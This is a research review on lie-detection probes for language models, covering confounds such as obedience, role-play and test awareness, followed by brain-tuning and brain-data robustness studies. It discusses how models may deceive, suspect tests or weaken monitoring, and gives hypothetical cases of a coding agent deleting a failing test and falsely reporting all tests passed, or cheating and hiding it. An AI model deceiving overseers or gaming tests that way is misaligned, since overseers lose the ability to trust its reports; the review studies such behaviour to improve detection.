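Even when a probe generalises perfectly, it can be unclear what it detects. In *Rift* (2026), researchers trained a probe on a small Qwen model's honest and false answers about 12 geography facts. The probe perfectly separated honest from false answers about science and history, and probes trained on those subjects transferred too. But the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, so the probe may have recognised the template. *Rift* notes that a stricter test would train the probe on one format of deception and test it on another. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) cites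 evidence that linear probes often fail when statements change from affirmative to negative, because they confuse negation with lying.

### Is the probe detecting obedience?

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and the newer Gemma 4. They gave each model 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of the state in Orwell's *1984*. For nearly 1,500 questions, they collected one answer from the persona and one from the model's usual assistant, which made 8,916 answers across the three models.

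In this dataset, a probe could classify every answer correctly by detecting which persona the prompt described. So the researchers also inserted both answers after the same persona prompt, making a flat-earther persona appear to say once that the Earth is flat and once that it is round. Many of the probes failed, particularly in this version.

To find out what the probes were detecting, the researchers built three more tests. Each contrasts truth with a property that usually accompanies it.

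| Property | How the test separates it from truth |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | The prompt contains examples in which a scoring rule rewards false answers, so the model becomes more likely to give a false answer than a true one |
| The persona's belief | The model plays someone who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but who may or may not say so |
| Compliance | The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the model's answer is either "(13)", which is correct, or "[11]", which follows the instruction |

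A probe that detected only compliance would always rate "[11]" as more truthful than "(13)", giving an AUC of 0, which is worse than guessing. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. A likely reason is that lying and disobedience occur together in ordinary training data, because a model trained to be honest disobeys that training when it lies.

von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on elementary facts, adding examples in which the correct answer conflicts with an instruction. It passed all three tests and separated true from false answers better than the earlier probes did. This is encouraging, though the same team designed both the probe and the tests, and other confounds may remain.

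The new probe also doesn't detect an intention to deceive. The team counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. By that definition, a model playing a flat-earther at a user's request is lying, even though the user knows it is playing a part. The team chose this definition because false statements can do harm whatever the model's reason for making them. But the definition doesn't cover misleading someone with only true statements.

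### Why real deception is hard to label

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack good examples of strategic deception partly because models in their usual assistant role have seldom deceived anyone unprompted. Many researchers have used fictional scenarios instead. In one scenario from the MASK benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who knows about a breach at a secure facility, and the President asks whether the documents there are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, adding stage directions about its rigid posture and steady gaze. The benchmark would count this as dishonest, but the model may just be playing a part, like an actor who says the same lines on stage without lying to the audience.

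Gemini's other answers also suggest that it recognised the fiction. When the researchers asked what job the writer of such a prompt probably had, it often guessed AI safety researcher or AI engineer. When they told it to stop role-playing, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again. A probe trained on these answers might learn to detect fiction, and it might not notice when a model is actually deceiving someone.

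In other cases, a prompt may change what the model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini usually kept saying it was Qwen when questioned. A prompt telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Smith and colleagues think the first prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake. A researcher who assumed that Gemini still knew what it was would have labelled the statement a lie.

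A wrong answer may also be a clumsy refusal. In an early version of one test, users stated a harmful purpose, then asked a multiple-choice question and requested only a letter in reply. Gemma 3 often chose a wrong letter and then told the user it had done so to obstruct them. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to explain this. Gemma 3 may have been trying to refuse while still following the format instruction.

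Beliefs are easier to attribute to animals and people than to models because their desires are clearer and their actions can contradict the signals they give. Someone who says the ice is safe but walks around the pond probably doesn't believe it. When a model that only converses contradicts itself, there are no actions to compare with its words, so it may be unclear which statement reflects its belief. Models that act as agents provide better evidence. If a coding agent deletes a failing test and then reports that all the tests passed, its report conflicts with the log, though the agent may still have acted out of habit.

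Philosophers also disagree about what it takes to have a belief. On one view, a system believes something only if an internal structure represents it, and a probe might find that structure. Smith and colleagues prefer Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict the system's behaviour. On this view, a system could have beliefs without any representation for a probe to read. They give the extreme example of a huge table of stored replies. Some of the replies might look like strategic deception, but a probe trained on a few of them would find no common pattern for identifying the rest.

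Researchers have several ways to get better labels, and Smith and colleagues consider all of them useful but incomplete:

- They can look for statements that the model knows to be false, whatever its intention. This is easier than identifying deceptive intent, but they still have to establish what the model believes.
- They can use the reasoning that a model writes before answering. An explicit plan to deceive is a clear label, but a probe trained on such plans may detect only talk of deception and miss a model that deceives without writing its plan down.
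- They can train a belief into a model with synthetic documents, as Højmark and colleagues did for beliefs about graders. They then have to check that the model really holds the belief, which is difficult if it has also learned to hide it.

### Models that suspect a test

Most examples of deception come from tests, and a model may suspect that it is being tested. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether prompts from MASK looked like ones from ordinary use. The larger, newer models generally rated most of them implausible. The question itself may have prompted these doubts, but if a model has them during a test, labels from that test are harder to trust. Researchers could check the labels against the model's actions and written reasoning. However, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports signs from pre-release tests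 that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

An honest answer may show only how the model behaves when it treats a prompt as a test, and a deceptive answer may be role-play in what it treats as an exercise. In either case, the model's internal pattern could differ from the one that occurs during the same behaviour in ordinary use.

Test awareness can also be a confound. Suppose researchers take their deceptive examples from tests, where the model suspects it is being evaluated 90% of the time, and their honest examples from ordinary conversations, where it suspects this 5% of the time. A probe that detected only this suspicion would correctly classify 90% of the deceptive examples and 95% of the honest ones. Taking both kinds of example from the same tests would remove this confound, but it would not show whether the probe works when the model suspects nothing.

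*When Pinocchio's nose does not grow* describes a study in which volunteers committed a mock theft and then answered questions about it in a brain scanner. The experimenters told them that a lie detector was on during some parts of the interrogation and off during others. Activity in the left temporal pole and around the right hippocampus increased during lies only when the volunteers believed the detector was on. A decoder that relied on those regions might miss lies told by people who thought nobody was checking.

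### What the scanner's record implies for probes

Some of the scanner's weaknesses don't apply to language models. An fMRI signal is slow and noisy, and Semrau complained of fatigue after his second scan. Researchers can record a model's activity exactly, and they can run it on the same question thousands of times from the same starting state. They can also insert a true answer where a persona would have given a false one, as von Klinski and colleagues did, which nobody can do with a person in a scanner. So the low accuracy of brain decoders on single statements is little reason to expect low accuracy from probes.

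Researchers can also strengthen or remove the direction in a model's activations that a probe reads. If this changes whether the model gives a false answer, the model was probably using the information in that direction, which decoding alone cannot show. But the direction might represent obedience or fiction rather than lying, since changing either of those could also change the answer.

Exact recordings cannot correct a badly chosen contrast. Selfishness caused errors in the brain decoder, and compliance caused errors in several of the probes, because each varied along with lying in the training data. Better access may even make the problem harder to notice, since a probe can separate examples almost perfectly by the wrong property. Repeatable trials also make it tempting to retest until something passes, as with Semrau's third scan. A researcher who tries many layers, prompts and training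 sets and reports the best probe has done this, so the final test should use data that played no part in choosing the probe.

Lies are harder to label in language models than in people. In the study by Lee and colleagues, players could see the payoffs, so the researchers had good reason to think that a player who sent a false message knew it was false. A language model's prompt may change its beliefs or start a role-play, so a false statement is weaker evidence of a lie. The scanner studies had better labels but still had serious confounds.

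The record of lie detection in brain scanners should therefore lower confidence in any probe that researchers have tested only on instructed lies or role-play. It gives no reason to assume that a probe has the same error rates as a brain decoder, whether those rates are high or low. The Sixth Circuit's question about error rates outside the laboratory also applies to probes, and nobody can yet answer it for strategic deception. A flag from a probe may be a reason to examine a model's logs more closely, but investigators can't rule out deception just because a probe raised no flag.

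Lee and colleagues' control game suggests a better test for probes. Researchers could collect cases where a coding agent cheats on a task and hides it, and cases where it cheats in the same way but openly says so. A probe that flagged both equally would be detecting cheating. If it flagged only the concealed cases, including on new tasks and when the agent showed no sign of suspecting a test, that would be much better evidence that it detects deception.

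## Models trained to be more or less brain-like

Most of the similarities discussed so far were unintended, but researchers can also change a model's similarity to the brain on purpose. If that similarity matters for safety, making a model more brain-like should make it behave more safely than an otherwise equal copy, and making it less brain-like should make it behave less safely. Several teams have raised or lowered models' brain scores, but they have mostly measured the effects on language ability or the recognition of altered images.

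### Training a model to predict the brain badly

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, changed the brain scores of small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. They used fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading 11 stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, a storytelling programme. They fine-tuned each model, meaning that they continued its training briefly on new material, with two outputs. One predicted words in the text, as before. The other, a "brain head", predicted the reader's brain activity from the model's internal activity. Training minimised

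loss = 0.1 × word-prediction error + 10 × brain loss.

To make a model more brain-like through brain-tuning, the researchers set the brain loss to the negative of the correlation between predicted and recorded activity. To make a model less brain-like, they added gradient reversal. The brain head still learns to predict the recordings as well as it can, but each correction changes sign before it reaches the rest of the model. If a larger weight in the model would help the head, training makes that weight smaller. The model gradually loses the information that the head relies on, while the word-prediction term preserves the model's ordinary performance.

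Merlin and Toneva made the matched controls with the same procedure, including the reversal, but shuffled the brain images so that they no longer corresponded to the text. They compared a misaligned model with its control only if the misaligned model predicted the brain significantly worse and the two predicted words about equally well. For BERT and *Harry Potter*, the models for six of the eight participants met both conditions.

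They then ran more than 200 language tests. In each, they used a probe to predict some property from the model's activity, such as a word's part of speech or whether a sentence like "A sketch of lights do not appear" is grammatical. A model won a test if its probe did significantly better over six random starts.

| Model and text | Did the misaligned models do worse overall? | Areas with a significant difference |
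|---|---|---|
| BERT, *Harry Potter* | Yes | Syntax, semantics, morphology, reasoning, discourse |
| BERT, *Moth* | Yes | Syntax, semantics |
| Llama, *Harry Potter* | Yes | Syntax, semantics |
| Llama, *Moth* | Yes | Syntax, morphology |
| GPT-2, *Harry Potter* | Not quite significantly (p = 0.055) | None |
| GPT-2, *Moth* | No consistent difference | None |

The misaligned models won significantly fewer tests on average across all six combinations, but the difference was not significant in any single area. Win rates also don't measure how large the losses were.

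Merlin and Toneva conclude that similarity to the brain is necessary for linguistic competence, but their control does not rule out that gradient reversal did harm simply by removing information about language. The control used shuffled brain images, which have no systematic relation to the text, so gradient reversal had little information to remove. Real images do relate to the text, partly through word meanings, so removing whatever predicts them probably removes information about language. A stricter control would apply gradient reversal to something else that is predictable from the text, such as another language model's activity. If that did as much harm, the effect would not be specific to brain similarity.

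The brain-tuned models beat the controls in all six combinations. But unlike the brain-tuned models, the controls had gone through gradient reversal, so the original models are a useful second comparison. The brain-tuned models did significantly better than the original models in four of the six combinations.

The paper's introduction mentions the hope that brain-like models may be safer and more trustworthy, citing the roadmap by Mineault and colleagues. Its experiments don't test this, because they measure only linguistic competence. For example, a model could lose the ability to represent verb tense without becoming more willing to help with fraud.

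### Brain-tuning speech models

In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) had earlier applied brain-tuning to the speech models Wav2vec2.0, HuBERT and the part of Whisper that encodes sound, each with about 90 million parameters. The recordings came from eight people who each listened to 6.4 hours of stories. The team tuned a separate copy of each model for each person and held out one story for testing.

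In language regions, brain scores rose by about 30% for Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT but not significantly for Whisper. No model improved significantly in the primary auditory cortex. In all three, however, the match with language regions came to depend less on simple properties of the sound. The team measured this dependence by removing a property from the model's activity and recalculating the brain score. If the score falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the property accounts for 40% of the original score.

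All three models also improved on five of six practical tasks, including speech recognition and word identification. On the sixth, recognising emotion, one model improved slightly and the other two got slightly worse. Tuning on shuffled scans did not produce these gains, and tuning on the activity of a larger speech model generally produced smaller ones. These controls suggest that the brain recordings contributed something useful. The recordings may have supplied general information about meaning, because tuning the speech models on the activity of text models helped with two of the tasks where brain-tuning helped most.

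The gains in brain prediction can extend to new people. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) reports that models tuned on several people's brain recordings needed about a fifth as much data from a new person to match the original model's brain score.

Toneva presents brain-tuning mainly as a way to make models more useful for studying the brain. For AI developers, the benefits so far are mostly gains in capability. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes a related method that steers language models along directions they share with fMRI recordings of people doing tasks. The method raised reasoning accuracy by up to 13 percentage points across ten models. Better reasoning does not by itself make a model safer, and Mineault and colleagues say they prefer approaches that improve safety without greatly increasing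 capability.

### Robustness from mouse and monkey cortex

Vision experiments come closer to measuring safety. An adversarial image is one an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network misclassify it. In an example Mineault and colleagues show, a network confidently labels an altered photograph of a chihuahua as a microwave. Resistance to these attacks is part of robustness, one of the three kinds of safety work in their roadmap.

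Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from brains how to regularize machines*, showed images to mice and recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex. They then trained networks to classify images while also matching the similarities between the mice's responses. The loss was

loss = classification error + α × Σ (arctanh S_network − arctanh S_brain)²

where S is the similarity between the responses to two images, Σ adds up the penalties for all pairs, and α sets how much they count. If two images have a similarity of 0.8 in the brain and 0.2 in the network, that pair adds about 0.8α to the loss. Because the recordings were noisy, the team took the brain similarities from a model it had trained to predict the neurons.

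Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) used a similar approach with a later stage of the monkey visual system in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*. The roadmap lists the gains from these and related experiments, all relative to networks with no special defence.

| Brain data | Test | Gain in accuracy, percentage points |
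|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 neurons in mouse V1 | Random noise, 10 image classes | 22.5 |
| The same mouse neurons | Random noise, 100 image classes | 12.9 |
| 188 neurons in macaque inferior temporal cortex | Adversarial changes to images like those used in training | 13.3–20.9 |
| The same macaque neurons | Adversarial changes to a different set of images | 9.6–11.1 |
| 102 neurons in macaque V1, used to design a network's first stage | Strong adversarial changes | 18.1–37.1 |

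These gains are substantial but easy to overestimate. The mouse figures are for random noise, which is much easier to resist than changes designed to fool the network, although Li and colleagues also found some improvement against such changes. The monkey study tested only tiny changes. In one test, no pixel could change by more than 0.001 of the full brightness range, about a quarter of one step on the usual 255-step scale.

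The largest gains in robustness may be partly illusory. Many attacks calculate which change to each pixel would most increase the network's error. A network that makes this calculation unreliable can defeat such an attack and still be vulnerable to others. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, had to exclude seven networks with the V1-like first stage because a standard set of attacks would not run on them. They suspect that earlier tests overestimated these networks' robustness because the attacks relied on this calculation.

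### Was the brain data necessary?

In *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024) found that the similarities from the mouse V1 model correlated at 0.83 with the similarities between the images' raw pixels. They replaced the brain similarities with pixel similarities reduced to three values: 1 above a threshold such as 0.8, −1 below the negative of that threshold, and 0 in between. Networks trained this way resisted random noise and two kinds of attack about as well as networks trained on mouse data. Neither resisted a third attack, called SimBA. The training method is therefore useful even without the mouse recordings that led researchers to it.

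This result may not apply to the monkey study, because the inferior temporal cortex represents objects in a way that raw pixels do not. But a broader comparison also gives little reason to expect more brain-like networks to be more robust in general. Hoak and colleagues attacked 118 vision networks and compared their robustness with their scores on 106 benchmarks. Average similarity to neural recordings explained at most 13% of the variance in robustness. Similarity to human behaviour explained about 7% under the weakest attack and had no significant relation to robustness under stronger ones.

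The link between resisting attacks and resembling the brain is also weak in the other direction. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) tested nine networks trained to resist attacks and found them no more similar to monkey visual cortex than ordinary networks.

Copying single neurons may be the wrong aim. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) found that units in the most robust networks were at least as hard to disturb as individual recording sites in the monkey inferior temporal cortex. *A comment on Guo et al* (2022) replies that this does not mean monkeys' perception is fragile, because the brain may recognise objects from the combined activity of many neurons. If so, recordings of a few hundred neurons could miss much of what makes perception robust.

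### Comparison with adversarial training

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the network during training and teach it the correct answers for the altered images. The brain-data experiments mostly used undefended networks for comparison, so Mineault and colleagues ran simulations to test brain matching against adversarial training. They trained a small network to be robust and used it in place of the brain. Other networks learned the same task, with or without matching the robust network's internal similarities. On the smallest dataset, accuracy under attack was 45% with ordinary training, 62% with matching and 68% with adversarial training. Adding matching to adversarial training raised accuracy by at most one more percentage point.

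This was a favourable test for the brain-data approach, because the simulated brain was known to be robust and could be recorded without noise. In a second simulation with natural images, the benefit shrank and eventually disappeared as the researchers added noise to the recordings. Adversarial training also has limits, and the roadmap notes that even the best defended networks lagged behind people despite using enormous amounts of computation. Brain data could still suggest a better method, but it has not replaced adversarial training.

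### How much brain data a transfer would need

One way to reduce the noise is to train a network to predict neurons accurately and then use its predictions in place of the recordings, as Li and colleagues did. Mineault and colleagues pooled ten studies to estimate how much recording this would take. They modelled the share of predictable variance that such a network captures as

share = σ(a log t + c)

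where t is recording time, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and a and c are fitted to the data. To reach 80%, they projected about 3 hours of recording in macaque V1, 8 hours in mouse V1 and 26 hours in macaque V4. A single recording session with current electrodes can last three to four hours at most. The projections assume natural images much like those used in training, so they don't cover adversarial images.

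They also concern predictions for single neurons, whereas transferring robustness mainly requires what the roadmap calls the core, the part of the network that all the neurons share. In one mouse dataset, the exponent a was 1.13 for the part specific to each neuron but only 0.15 for the core. An improvement that required twice as much data for the neuron-specific part would therefore require about 185 times as much for the core (2^(1.13/0.15)). Laboratories can get some of this data by pooling recordings from several animals. With a core already trained on eight other mice, 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse worked as well as 76 minutes without the pretrained core.

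For language models, Mineault and colleagues recommend recording brain activity from a few people for at least tens of hours each, and ideally hundreds. They add that brain data would be worth collecting only if it revealed something behaviour does not, or provided information more efficiently. They estimate that behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second, and the best fMRI text decoder about 7.

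### No test of honesty or harmful behaviour

No published study appears to have measured honesty, compliance with harmful requests or goal-directed behaviour in a model after brain-tuning. In the closest study, *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT and three related models on ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday moral judgements, on fMRI recordings of people judging whether actions were morally wrong, or on both.

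Adding the brain data did not consistently improve the models' moral judgements compared with training on ETHICS alone, nor did it make the models significantly more brain-like. The largest model's brain score was 0.271 before any fine-tuning and 0.273 after training on both ETHICS and the brain data. The experiment therefore can't show whether greater similarity would have improved the judgements. Mineault and colleagues suggest there may have been too little brain data. Even a positive result would have been only about a model's ability to label actions as wrong, which a deceptive model could also have.

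A proper test would need controls, because fine-tuning can affect safety whatever data is used. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that fine-tuning a Mistral model on Dolly, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, made its responses to harmful requests more toxic on average. One fine-tuned model refused a harmful request on one attempt and produced racist comments on another. Researchers would therefore have to ask each question many times and compare the brain-tuned model with copies tuned on shuffled brain scans or on another model's activity.

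Researchers could then give all the copies tasks in which an agent can cheat and hide it, or instil in them conflicting beliefs about what graders and users want, as Højmark and colleagues did. If the brain-tuned copy alone became more honest, and the brain-misaligned copy became less so, that would be evidence that similarity to the brain matters for safety.

### Would a human-like model be safe?

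An obvious objection to using the brain as a model for safe AI is that human brains also produce lies, prejudice and war. Mineault and colleagues agree that a naive copy would reproduce human weaknesses along with human strengths. Even copying an admirable person would raise hard questions about values and identity, and the copy might behave differently in new circumstances. They propose copying only selected properties, such as robust perception, cooperation and theory of mind.

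This is a reasonable reply for perception, because researchers can define robustness and test for it without copying anything else. It is less convincing for theory of mind, because a system that understands what people believe can both help and deceive them more effectively. Whether copying that ability makes a model safer depends on what the model uses it for.

Brain-tuning also gives researchers limited control over which properties a model acquires. Toneva notes that recordings of people following stories reflect perception, language, memory and prediction together. Researchers can choose the brain regions and the stimuli, but any change that makes the model better at predicting the recordings lowers the loss, whether or not it gives the model the property they wanted to copy.
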